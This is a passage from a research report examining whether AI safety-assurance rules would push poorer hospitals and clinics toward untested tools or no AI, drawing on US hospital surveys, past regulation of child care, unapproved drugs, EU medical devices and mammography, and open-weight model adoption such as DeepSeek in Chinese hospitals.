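Chang and colleagues' 63% differs slightly from Nong's 61% for the same year, probably because the two teams treated incomplete answers differently. By either figure, most users test at least some of their models, and the main change is that more of them now test nearly all. In 2024, only about 3% of users said they had tested none of their models for accuracy, though another 15% did not know, which is itself a concern.

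The improvement did not extend to independent hospitals. The share of users that had tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in hospital systems, but went from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The sample included few independent users, so the small fall may be noise, but there is no sign of them catching up.

Part of this gap may reflect who did the testing. The question covers tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so if a system tests a model once at headquarters, all of its hospitals can truthfully say yes. System hospitals would then be pooling their testing, and would not necessarily be more careful individually.

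### Going without or going untested

We can use the same survey to roughly separate the hospitals that go without AI from those that use it mostly untested. To get the split below, we multiplied the share of each group that used predictive AI in 2024 (86% of hospitals in systems and 37% of independents) by the share that tests.

| Share of all hospitals, 2024 | Independent | In a system |
|---|---|---|
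| No predictive AI reported | 63% | 14% |
| Use it, and tested all or most models for accuracy | 15% | 65% |
| Use it, and did not report testing most models | 22% | 21% |

I did not expect the share of hospitals running mostly untested models (the bottom row) to be about the same in both groups. Independent hospitals that use AI are much less likely to test it, but this is offset by how few of them use it. The big difference is in the top row. If poor hospitals were mainly turning to untested tools, we would expect a larger share of independent hospitals in the bottom row.

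So the numbers are more consistent with poorer organisations going without AI than with displacement. The American Hospital Association also warns that for rural and independent hospitals with vulnerable patients, the technology gap "can become a care gap" (*4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap*, 2025).

But the surveys could easily miss displacement. The 2024 question covered only models that show their results inside the patient record or in an app launched from it. It would not count a nurse who pastes a patient's notes into a free chatbot, and the chief information officer, who usually fills in the form, may not know about it. Staff at a hospital in the top row may therefore be using plenty of AI. Providers may also have tested some of the models in the bottom row well, even if the hospitals did not.

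The surveys also include no question about why a hospital lacks AI. Local testing was largely voluntary at the time, so the surveys show which hospitals test when testing is mostly optional. The certification in responsible AI use that the Joint Commission launched in June 2026 is also voluntary, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant.

A hospital's software supplier is another strong explanation for low adoption. In 2024, 90% of hospitals with the market-leading patient record system used predictive AI, against 50% of the others. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same year's survey to study generative AI, the kind that writes text. They found that 69% of independent hospitals had no plans to use it within a year, against 32% of hospitals in systems. After they adjusted for the record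 supplier, experience with predictive AI and other differences between the hospitals, the gap shrank to about two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Among surveyed hospitals that already had generative AI or planned to within a year, those that did all three kinds of checking (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) were 12 percentage points less likely to have it already than those that did only one. Checking may slow adoption, or hospitals that check more may be more cautious in general. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't separate the two explanations.

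### The 2025 survey

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, October 2026) reports the next round of the survey, with answers from 2,203 hospitals. By 2025, 81% used some form of AI, 69% used predictive models and 77% used generative AI. The most common use, at 73%, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes.

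The share for generative AI tools built into the patient record rose very fast, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The overall 2025 figure of 77% also counts other tools, so it is not comparable with the 2024 figure. Because the wording changed, the apparent dip in predictive AI from 71% to 69% is not reliable evidence of a decline.

The gaps between rich and poor hospitals persisted, but they were smaller for generative AI. All of these figures allow for other differences between hospitals:

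| Compared with other hospitals | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| In a hospital system | 24 points more likely | 16 points more likely |
| Top fifth for operating margin | 13 points more likely | 11 points more likely |
| In the most deprived fifth of areas | 6 points less likely | 5.5 points less likely |
| Critical access hospital (very small and usually remote) | 8 points less likely | No clear difference |

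The last row is the most relevant to poor patients. Critical access hospitals still lag on predictive models, which need well-organised patient data, but do not clearly lag on tools that write text. Richwine and colleagues suggest that hospitals see the writing tools as lower risk and easier to install. Small hospitals' use of these tools is good for patients if the tools are sound, but it is also roughly what displacement would look like if those hospitals picked whatever was easiest to get. The published results do not include how many hospitals tested the tools.

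### What checking costs a hospital

Researchers have rarely measured what hospitals spend on checking AI. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed the published frameworks for overseeing AI in health care. They found that most assume the staff of a large academic centre, with experts in data science, statistics and IT, and they proposed a five-level scale to give smaller organisations achievable goals. Duke University's health system had put 52 models through a single review process. A hospital with two models needs much of the same expertise but can spread the cost over only those two.

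*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 studies, also lists unequal capacity for oversight among the main gaps in US regulation. Neither review estimates the financial cost of this inequality.

Studies that report costs tend to use figures from other sources. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a Korean study of software that predicts deaths in intensive care, uses a cost of about $890 per admission, which came from the developer and not from a hospital's accounts. In China, *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* concludes that published cases from large hospitals provide too little evidence to judge whether a poorer hospital could afford AI over the system's lifetime. It recommends that hospitals record the time staff spend on reviewing,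 correcting, training and IT support from the pilot onwards.

The best measurements come from the two US projects described earlier. Stanford's audit of two models took 115 hours, and the tests of an AI agent took 919. At an assumed $100 an hour, the audit would cost $11,500 and the tests about $92,000. Both are far below the $300,000 to $500,000 that Cohen heard from large hospital systems.

Those differences matter to a safety-net provider. A community health centre with $10 million in revenue and the 1.6% margin that such centres had in 2023 has $160,000 left at the end of the year. The Stanford audit would use up 7% of that surplus, and the agent tests would use up 57%. The low end of Cohen's range would use up nearly two years' surplus for one tool.

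## What happened when rules on drugs, devices and child care tightened

Governments have tightened safety rules in other fields, and researchers have followed some of the results for years. These cases offer evidence on compulsory rules that the hospital surveys cannot. US states set stricter staffing rules for child care, the FDA made sellers of old drugs apply for approval, the EU made device makers certify their products again, and Congress set national standards for breast X-rays. In each case, we can look at whether supply shrank, who lost access and what those people used instead.

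### Child care centres and the families near them

American parents can buy care from a centre with paid staff or from a family day care home, where one person looks after a few children at home. They can also hire a babysitter or ask a grandparent. States write most of their rules for centres, fewer for day care homes and usually none for relatives. A family that can no longer afford a centre can therefore legally switch to care that officials rarely check. Similarly, a nurse without a vetted AI tool can use an unvetted one on a phone.

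Hotz and Xiao (2005), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, studied how child care centres responded when states changed their rules. They used about 150,000 US census records of centres from 1987, 1992 and 1997. They treated each zip code as a separate market, because few parents travel more than 15 miles to a centre. They compared each state with itself over time, rather than strict states with lenient ones, because states that write strict rules may also have richer or more demanding parents. They also allowed for national trends and local conditions such as income and unemployment.

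The most important rule limits how many infants one worker may look after, which was about 4.4 on average. Lowering the limit by one infant reduced the number of child care centres in the average zip code by 0.37, or 10.8% of the 1987 average of 3.4 and 9.2% of the 1997 average of 4.0. Requiring directors to have one more year of education cut the number of centres by 3.2% to 3.8%. The centres that stayed open did not hire more staff, so they probably did not make up for the lost places, though Hotz and Xiao had no enrolment figures to confirm this.

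The loss of child care centres came from tightening the infant limit. Having an average limit rather than none reduced the number of centres by less than 2%, a difference that could be due to chance. That fits the economists' idea that a standard adds both cost and trust, but the estimate is shaky because only five states had no infant limit in 1987.

The effect also depended on how rich the area was. The table applies Hotz and Xiao's estimates to areas with different median household incomes, in 1997 dollars.

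| Median household income | Change in centres per zip code if the limit falls by one infant |
|---|---|
| $5,600 | −0.67 |
| $20,000 | −0.41 |
| $31,000 (about the 1990 average) | −0.21 |
| $42,000 | About 0 |
| $56,000 | +0.25 |

Hotz and Xiao use roughly the top and bottom rows as their examples of poor and rich markets. Hardly any neighbourhood has a median income of $5,600, so the $20,000 row is a better guide to what happened in poor areas. The loss there is still twice as large as in an average area. In rich areas, parents seem to have been willing to pay for the extra staff, and the number of centres grew.

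### Where the children went

If strict rules pushed children out of centres, day care homes in poor areas should have gained business. When a state lowered its infant limit for centres by one, the number of homes did not clearly change, but the average home's yearly revenue rose by about $1,800, a fifth of the 1997 average. Homes may have raised their prices a little, but Hotz and Xiao think most of the increase came from taking in more children, still with one adult in charge.

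However, the homes' revenue rose more in richer markets, where the number of centres was steady or growing, and fell in very poor markets, where centres were closing. So the clearest sign of displacement is in the places that lost the fewest centres. Poor families may have turned to relatives and babysitters, who do not appear in the data, or a parent may have stopped working. If a family used a babysitter, the rule would have moved the child to less regulated care. If a parent stayed home, the family would have gone without paid care and lost income, but the child would not necessarily have been harmed. Hotz and Xiao also had only state-level figures for day care homes, which are a crude basis for studying neighbourhoods.

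The remaining centres were better on one measure, accreditation by a national association, which requires passing a site visit and meeting standards well above any state's minimum. Lowering the infant limit by one raised the accredited share by about four percentage points, compared with a 1997 average of 9.4%. Closures alone cannot explain this, because if 9.2% of centres closed and none of them were accredited, the share would rise only to about 10.4%.

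Hotz and Xiao conclude that quality rose mainly in richer areas, but this is their least secure finding. For staffing limits, the difference between rich and poor areas could be due to chance. Tightening an existing limit by one infant raised accreditation by about 4.0 points in their example of a rich area and 4.7 in their example of a poor one. Rich areas gained more only when Hotz and Xiao compared having a limit with having none.

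### Newer studies of child care

Lee, Sojourner and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Child Care Regulations on Child Care Markets*, repeated the exercise with data from 2011 to 2017 and found a much smaller effect. They estimated that tightening the limit from 13 children per worker to 10 would cut the number of providers by 3.1%, which they could not distinguish from zero. Only seven states and the District of Columbia changed their ratios in those years, and three of the eight loosened them. The largest change was about half the size of a move from 13 to 10.

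The number of centres with 20 to 49 staff fell, and the decline was concentrated in low-income counties. This agrees with Hotz and Xiao, but the low-income result is weak and is no longer statistically significant once Lee and colleagues adjust for local conditions.

Lee and colleagues also compared providers within 10 miles of state borders. If strict rules drive centres away, more of them should open on the lenient side, where they can still reach many of the same parents. The researchers found no such pattern. In the poorest third of border areas, the draft reports more child care workers on the strict side, though the size of the numbers suggests that two column headings were swapped and that the strict side had more providers instead. Neither result looks like displacement. The draft is preliminary, and neighbouring areas with strict and lenient rules may differ in other ways.

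There are few rule changes to study, which weakens the whole field. Ali, Herbst and Makridis (2021), in *Minimum Quality Regulations and the Demand for Child Care Labor*, noted that earlier estimates relied on few changes, and used online job advertisements to get more detail. Price comparisons have a different problem. The think tank AEI found that infant care costs an average of $22,362 a year in the states with the strictest staff-to-child ratios and $10,837 in those with the loosest. Staff are the main cost of child care, so strict ratios surely explain part of the gap, but wages and rents may explain much of the rest.

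Hotz and Xiao's 10% is therefore better read as the loss in one decade than as a general rule. The finding that closures tend to happen in poorer places has held up somewhat better.

### Poor children who gained and poor children who lost

Counts of centres do not show what happened to individual children, so García Vázquez (2026), in *The equilibrium effects of state-mandated minimum staff-to-child ratios*, tried to estimate this with a simulation. The model uses survey data on US children born in 2001, including their skills, their parents' finances and the quality of the care they received. In the model, families choose the hours and quality of care they buy, or use a parent or relative instead. García Vázquez varied the rules from the loosest in any state to the strictest, which for toddlers meant from nine children per centre worker to three.

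Under stricter rules, paid child care became better and more expensive, and families bought less of it. Single mothers cut their hours 2.5 to 5 times as much as two-parent families did, depending on the child's age. The table compares single mothers' children who gained the most skills with those who lost the most.

| Single mothers, by child's result | Largest gains | Largest losses |
|---|---|---|
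| Family's starting net worth | $9,500 | $14,400 |
| Mother's hourly wage | $9 | $10 |
| Quality score of care by relatives | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Change in hours of paid care | +17 | −2,138 |
| Change in hours with relatives | −207 | +1,563 |
| Change in hours with the mother | +190 | +574 |

The children who gained the most and those who lost the most both came from poor families, but those who gained the most were from the poorer group. Their mothers had fewer hours of help from relatives, so they kept using paid care, which had improved. The mothers whose children lost the most cut paid care by 70%. Relatives took over nearly three-quarters of those hours, and their care scored badly.

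This is almost exactly the kind of displacement in the clinic example. It hurts some poor people and helps others, depending on how good the free substitute is and how tempting it is. People with a convenient but bad alternative fared worse than people with none.

In an earlier version of the work, García-Vázquez (2024) reported that stricter rules raised skills at the start of school at every level of the distribution except the lowest. The average would rise even though the weakest children did no better or fell back. These results come from a model and depend on how well it captures the way parents choose.

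Currie and Hotz (2001), in *Accidents Will Happen?*, compared accident rates as US states introduced rules on caregivers' education, insurance and inspections. They estimated that requiring caregivers to have a high school education would prevent 7.8 deaths per 100,000 children under five, compared with 215 accidental deaths that did not involve car passengers. The rule also made care more expensive and pushed some children out of regulated care. Earlier research had found 14.3 injuries needing medical attention per 100 children a year in day care centres, and 35 per 100 in the community at large.

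The death records cover every child, including those whose parents could no longer afford a centre. The estimated fall in deaths under the rule is therefore a net figure that counts any extra deaths among those children. It does not show how that group fared.

Currie and Hotz found that the education rule cut the chance of a reported injury by 72% across all children in their survey, which is hard to believe. By their own figures, at least four in five fatal accidents happen outside child care, so a rule about caregivers could hardly prevent that many injuries. States that adopted the rule probably differed in other ways too. The journal version, *Accidents will happen?*, links the safety gain to the education of centre directors and again finds that such rules push some children out of regulated care.

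### Old drugs and the reward for approval

Until 1962, US drug makers had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. Hundreds of older drugs stayed on sale for decades without modern approval. In 2006, the FDA launched its Unapproved Drugs Initiative, telling makers to apply for approval or withdraw their drugs. This is close to what a strict rule on existing AI tools would do, because doctors were already using these drugs and had to wait for the evidence.

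The FDA also offered companies a reward for winning approval. According to Citeline's *Drug Price Hikes Shortages Follow FDA Crackdown On Unapproved Drugs*, the agency told companies that it might give later applicants less time before acting against them, so the first company to win approval could have the market to itself for a while. Some approved drugs also received formal periods of exclusivity, when the FDA will not approve certain competing versions.

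*Study Finds FDA Action on Unapproved Drugs Led to Higher Prices* (Mezher, 2017) describes research by Ravi Gupta and colleagues on 34 classes of drugs that the FDA targeted between 2006 and 2015. The researchers compared the two years before and after the FDA acted or a maker acted voluntarily. In the 26 classes for which they found prices, the lowest price rose by a median of 37%. For ten drugs that were later approved, the median rise was 122%.

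Supply also became less reliable. Shortages affected 17 of the 34 classes before the change and 25 afterwards, and the median shortage lengthened from 31 days to 217. The study had no comparison group, and shortages of many US drugs were getting worse around 2010 and 2011, so some of this may have happened anyway.

Patients got little new evidence in return. At least one drug won approval in 19 of the classes, but new clinical trials supported approval in only two of those classes. Approvals in the others relied on published research, on tests showing that the drug reached the blood in the same way as an existing product, or on both. In the remaining 15 classes, no drug had won approval by the end of the study. If those drugs were dangerous or useless, their removal was a benefit that data on prices and shortages do not measure.

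### How much of the price rise came from the safety rule

The initiative both demanded evidence and reduced competition for a period, and either could raise prices. For the drugs with the largest increases, the size of the rise suggests that reduced competition mattered more. Colchicine, an old treatment for gout, went from less than $1 for 30 pills to almost $200 after one company gained exclusive rights, according to *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*. Suppose the evidence had cost $10 million, an invented figure, and the company sold a million packs a year. Adding $10 to each pack would recover that cost in a year, so the need for evidence alone cannot explain an increase of about $199.

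Other studies found similar effects. Gunter, Kesselheim and Rome, in *Market Exclusivity and Changes in Competition and Prices*, followed the 21 drugs approved under the initiative up to June 2020. Healio (2021) reports that the median drug had 3.42 years without a direct competitor, and that the median price rise was 157%. Vizient, which buys supplies for hospitals, looked at four hospital drugs whose prices rose by 525% to 1,644% after approval, according to the American Hospital Association (2020). Vizient's members pay those prices, so it has a stake in the issue, and four drugs are too few to represent the programme.

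The first company to win approval for a drug can keep its advantage for years, as happened with vasopressin, a hospital drug that raises blood pressure. Par Pharmaceuticals won approval in 2014, and the FDA ordered the other makers to stop. By January 2022 Par had listed 14 patents, the last of which runs until 2035. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reports that Par was the only seller until 2021, when a court ruled that a generic version did not infringe the patents.

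Gupta's 37% is probably closer to the rule's effect than Vizient's figures, because it includes drug classes where several companies still competed, but it does not isolate that effect either. A study could isolate it by comparing drugs that had to meet the same evidence standard, some with exclusivity and some without, but nobody seems to have done this.

The studies also compare drugs rather than patients, so they cannot show whether poor people lost more. Sharma, Schumock and Saffore (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drug Initiative*, warned that large price increases and declining unit sales might harm health. Of the 21 drugs that Gunter and colleagues followed, 13 had a similar generic that a doctor could prescribe but a pharmacist could not simply swap in. The median drug among those 13 lacked one for only 0.64 years. Patients on the other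 eight could pay, switch to a different kind of treatment or go without.

The US health department ended the initiative in November 2020 because it had raised prices while producing little new clinical evidence. The department brought it back in May 2021, after a change of government. The FDA said the decision to end it contained "multiple legal and factual inaccuracies", according to Endpoints News' *With few remaining unapproved drugs, researchers tell FDA its Unapproved Drugs Initiative*. Harvard researchers then argued that the initiative was no longer needed in that form because so few unapproved drugs remained.

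An AI regulator could make the same mistake. If a rule removed every AI retina reader except the first to pass its tests, the price would rise by far more than the tests cost, and poor clinics would blame the tests. The regulator could avoid this by letting several providers rely on shared evidence or by giving them all the same deadline.

### Medical devices in Europe

In 2010, French inspectors found that a company had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Partly in response, the EU in 2017 adopted its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. The regulation requires stronger clinical evidence, even for devices already on sale, so makers have to get their old products recertified. Private organisations called notified bodies check the evidence and issue certificates that last up to five years.

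By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. In March 2023, lawmakers moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, if the maker had applied in time. Much of the early damage therefore came from a shortage of people to do the checking, rather than from the cost of meeting the standard.

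As with AI tools for small markets, certification adds most to the cost of each device when few patients need it. If certification costs €250,000 for five years, a maker that sells 50,000 stents a year pays €1 per stent, but a maker that sells 200 heart catheters a year for newborn babies pays €250 per catheter. If the price cannot rise that much, the maker stops selling the catheter. Children's heart specialists have warned about losing this kind of product. Without it, a surgeon may use up old stock or adapt a device meant for adults, which nobody has tested properly on babies.

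Here the people harmed are those with rare conditions, including patients of rich hospitals. Who copes might still depend on money, since a large hospital can search abroad for a replacement, but the surveys do not measure that.

The best evidence on withdrawals comes from Commission-funded surveys that asked manufacturers and notified bodies about costs, delays and dropped products. Manufacturers chose whether to answer, so those with complaints are probably overrepresented. Surveys by the industry's trade association have the same weakness, and the association has a stronger motive to find problems. The surveys also cannot show how many of the withdrawn products were obsolete or unsafe ones that the regulation was meant to remove.

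In one survey, large manufacturers reported a bigger fall than small ones in the share of new devices they launch in Europe first, even though fixed costs are usually expected to weigh more on small companies. A large company can launch in the United States and come to Europe later, which leaves European patients waiting. A small European company often has its doctors, customers and staff at home, so it cannot leave as easily.

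The EU has since softened the rules. EU guidance from 2024 lets makers of devices for rare conditions (those affecting no more than 12,000 people a year in the EU) launch with less clinical evidence if they collect more afterwards. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a wider reform that would drop the five-year limit on certificates, cut fees for the smallest companies and ease the path for rare-disease devices. The European Parliament and national governments have to agree on such a proposal before it becomes law. Meanwhile, the postponed deadlines have let many old devices that have never met the new standard stay on sale.

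### Breast X-rays in the United States

The US rules on mammography are the best evidence that strict requirements need not cause large losses. Before the rules, the quality of breast X-rays varied widely, and a poor image could hide a tumour. Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in 1992, and from October 1994 almost every facility needed a certificate to operate. To be certified, a facility had to use suitable equipment, employ trained staff and produce clear images of a test object. Inspectors then visited every year.

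Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed the results in 1995 and 1997 in two reports titled *Mammography Services*. It concluded that X-ray quality had improved. A few facilities closed rather than comply, but women could usually find a certified one nearby. The auditors also found that facilities broke fewer rules at their second annual inspection than at their first, which is better evidence of improvement than a single pass rate because it compares the same facilities over time.

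The reviews have limits. The law applied nationwide at once, so there were no states without it to compare against. Many facilities had already joined a voluntary accreditation scheme that the American College of Radiology had run since 1987, so the new law was less disruptive. The reviews also could not show that the law reduced deaths from breast cancer.

In 2006, the same office, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, found enough capacity nationwide but possible access problems in some places. Where facilities had closed, women sometimes faced long journeys or waits, and poor and uninsured women were among those most affected. These closures came a decade after the standards took effect, often for financial reasons, so the law may have contributed but was not clearly the cause.

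Public money helped the facilities to comply. Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, had begun to pay for screening mammograms in 1991. A CDC programme paid for screening for poor women without insurance, and facilities that did at least half of their screening under it were exempt from the inspection fee. The government required higher quality but also paid for more scans, including for women whom a higher price would have deterred.

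### Why the losses differed

The four cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but some of the differences are large enough to be useful.

| | Child care | Old drugs | EU devices | Mammography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public help with the cost | Subsidies for some poor families | None tied to the rule | Little | Medicare, the CDC programme and a fee exemption |
| Enforcement | State by state | Orders to stop selling | No sale without a certificate, but with long extensions | Certificates and yearly inspections |
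| Alternative for those who lost out | Relatives, babysitters and day care homes | A similar drug in some cases | Old stock, rival products or adult devices | Almost none except another certified facility |
| Time to adjust | Varied by state | Short once a rival had won approval | Deadlines moved to 2027 and 2028 | Temporary certificates, with final rules in 1999 |
| Supply | Down about 10% in the older study, unclear in the newer one | More and longer shortages | Withdrawals, of uncertain number | Few closures |

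Public money is the most convincing explanation for the success of mammography. It addressed the problem in the pricing example, where the clinic's patients would have benefited from the better tool but the clinic could not pay for it. The child care subsidies reached only some families, and neither the FDA nor the EU arranged for anyone to cover the extra cost. Public money cannot be the only reason mammography succeeded, though, because the voluntary scheme had already prepared many facilities.

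Extra time helps only if the regulator uses it to build capacity. Mammography facilities could work under temporary certificates while someone checked them, and the final rules arrived five years after the first certificates. The EU also gave device makers several years, but too few notified bodies were ready, so the makers spent much of that time waiting. The delay to the AI Act's duties will help small providers if standards and assessors are ready by December 2027. Otherwise it will only postpone the wait.

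Enforcement worked best where the regulated activity was hard to hide. A mammogram needs an expensive machine in a known building, and insurers can refuse to pay a facility that has no certificate. A grandmother can look after a toddler without special equipment or a certificate. Stricter inspection of child care centres doesn't affect the care she gives, and no state would want to license her.

This difference in substitutes is probably the most useful one for AI. Retinal screening, like mammography, has no easy substitute, so a strict rule combined with money for poor clinics has a fair chance of working. Writing notes and answering patients' questions are more like child care, because staff can turn to a free chatbot instead. In García Vázquez's model, the children who lost the most were those whose families had a similarly convenient alternative.

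## Who adopts open-weight models and why

A clinic that can't afford a vetted tool could download an open-weight model and run it itself. If assurance rules push poorer organisations to do this, open-weight models should be most common among those organisations, and their use should rise after a rule takes effect. Use is rising, but the evidence links the rise more closely to price, control over data and blocked access to American services than to the cost of proving safety. In health care, the best-studied users are some of China's richest hospitals.

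### What downloads, tokens and surveys measure

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Models from Chinese companies had 1.15 billion downloads and models from American companies had 723 million. The figures don't separate downloads by the downloader's country, so they can't show whether poor organisations download more.

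Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users. Automated software tests fetch the same model repeatedly, while a hospital group can download a model once and use it at every site for years. About three-quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which need much less computing power than the largest ones. Automated tests also favour small models, so this share is weak evidence that many users have little money or a bad internet connection.

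Counts of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, reflect real use more closely. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months, according to Lambert and Brand. Their figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month and exclude people who run models on their own computers.

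观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a survey of 400 US business decision-makers that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned in September 2026. Chinese models took 89% of what American companies spent on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone took 61%. Over the year, open models' share of tokens grew from 11% to 19%. Open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed models. Companies also liked being able to train a model further on their own data and depend less on the big suppliers. The people surveyed controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending, or over $10 million each on average, so the results can't be applied to a clinic with 400 diabetic patients.

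Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, gave a more cautious account that summer, reporting that open-weight models were still "far from the norm" in business, though more popular in highly regulated industries. Both accounts can be right if a few heavy users process most of the tokens. The remark about regulated industries is the only hint in the business evidence that rules affect adoption. Kulp gives no figures for it, and banks and hospitals probably have privacy reasons to keep data on their own machines.

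An assurance rule could even make open-weight models less attractive. Downloadable models are a poor fit for buyers who need an accountable supplier, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A clinic that has to show evidence to an inspector can ask a vendor for it, but may have nobody to ask if it downloaded the model. The rule would then encourage the use of open models mainly at clinics willing to ignore it.

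Scientists usually name the model they used, so their choices are better documented than those of companies. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used a language model in the research. Among those that used a single model family, the share using an open-weight one reached 44% in the first half of 2026.

That growth was not a general move towards openness. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin found that 37.1% of the 2026 papers with Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, against 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Dunivin suggests cost, language, performance and availability as likely reasons, but studied which models scientists used and did not ask them why. The study also does not compare rich and poor institutions.

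### Countries where American services are hard to get

People in poorer countries are still much less likely to use any AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The gap widened from 10.6 percentage points in late 2025 to 12.1. As with American hospitals, going without AI seems to be the more common result of having little money.

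Among people who use AI, sanctions and blocked services predict the use of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a free chatbot and open weights, better than poverty does. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* gives shares of 25% in Iran and 23% in Syria, but only 11% to 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. If poverty were the main cause, the share would be higher in those four African countries than in Russia, which is far richer.

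Price still matters. Microsoft estimates that Africans use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions do, and notes that the chatbot needs no credit card. Huawei and other Chinese companies also promoted it there, and it was often the default chatbot on the companies' phones, so some users may not have chosen it.

These estimates come from Microsoft, which sells a rival product, and are based on its own usage data, adjusted for the devices people own. They appear to describe mainly DeepSeek's chatbot, which the company runs on its own servers. A nurse in Uganda who uses the chatbot is relying on an unvetted tool without having downloaded an open-weight model.

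Language can lead people to choose either open-weight or closed models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. As the models' Korean improved, the share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% to 30.7% in half a year, though a craze for AI-generated pictures and new government policies also contributed. DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models, gained almost no users there. People whose language the American models handle badly might choose differently.

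Offline use is the motive with the least evidence. In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026), Cersosimo tested nine small open models on 1,085 multiple-choice questions, and the best answered 76% correctly. Further training on one modest graphics chip raised that model's score by 27 points on a smaller test set. So an organisation without a data centre could run and adapt a model for a narrow task, but nobody seems to have counted how many clinics do this.

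### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and at least 300 Chinese hospitals had adopted it by early March, according to Shen in *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'*, which reports a warning from Chinese researchers about the clinical risks. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and official WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 deployments at 48 of the hospitals.

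Hospitals said that 60% of these deployments would help doctors make a diagnosis and 40% would recommend treatments or drugs. Half would help write clinical notes, and 48% would help patients book appointments.

Only 21 of the 58 announcements (36%) mentioned any test before launch. Thirteen gave a result, five named a risk and a way to handle it, and none explained how the hospital had done the testing or on what data. More than half did not state which version of DeepSeek the hospital was running. These were publicity notices, so 36% probably underestimates how many hospitals tested, but outsiders cannot check the tests that did happen.

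Published research does not fill the gap. Jiang and colleagues found 27 studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases, but none tested a model that one of these hospitals had deployed. The median study used 21 cases. If a model gets 19 of 21 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. A larger review, *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, rated two-thirds of 353 studies as low quality and 7% as high quality, and found no prospective clinical trials.

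Doctors' training also did not keep up with their use of AI. *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence* compares surveys of critical care doctors at large Chinese teaching hospitals before and after the DeepSeek release. The share using generative AI rose from 64.7% to 94.1%, while the share with any training stayed at about 13%. Each survey had different volunteers, so some of the rise may be due to differences in who answered.

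The rules that helped push these hospitals towards open weights were about data. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that every hospital that publicly described its set-up ran DeepSeek on its own servers, and attributes this partly to government policy and partly to the difficulty of removing patients' identities from records. A hospital generally can't install a closed model like ChatGPT on its own servers, so a duty to keep records on site favours models it can download.

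Models that are free to download also cost money to run. Lv and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of each size of DeepSeek and recorded which sizes hospitals chose. The table leaves out hospitals that did not report a size and one that ran both the 32-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions.

| Parameters | Estimated cost per year | Hospitals in China's top 20 | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
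| 7 billion | 50,000 to 100,000 yuan | 0 | 0 |
| 32 billion | 100,000 to 300,000 yuan | 1 | 4 |
| 70 billion | 400,000 to 1 million yuan | 0 | 3 |
| 671 billion | 2 million yuan or more | 5 | 2 |

Top hospitals mostly chose the largest version of DeepSeek's model, which costs at least about $280,000 a year. Other hospitals tended to run smaller versions, which DeepSeek trained to imitate the largest. Money therefore seems to affect which open model a hospital uses, as well as whether it uses one at all.

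Neither study can show what happened at poor clinics. Jiang and colleagues looked only at elite hospitals. Lv and colleagues took the first ten hospitals outside the elite to announce that they were using DeepSeek, and seven of those held China's top official grade. This sample would miss a village clinic that uses the free chatbot, because such a clinic would not put out an announcement.

Rich hospitals elsewhere are making similar choices. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university hospital that runs open models on its own servers and, unlike the Chinese hospitals, published a detailed test. The system answered 10% of 180 questions correctly with no documents, 81% when a fixed search supplied the passages, and 97% when the model could explore the documents itself. A developer's published scores could not have shown how much accuracy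 depended on the hospital's setup.

### Use before and after a restriction

No published study appears to compare open-weight use before and after an assurance rule. The closest evidence comes from bans and sudden losses of access.

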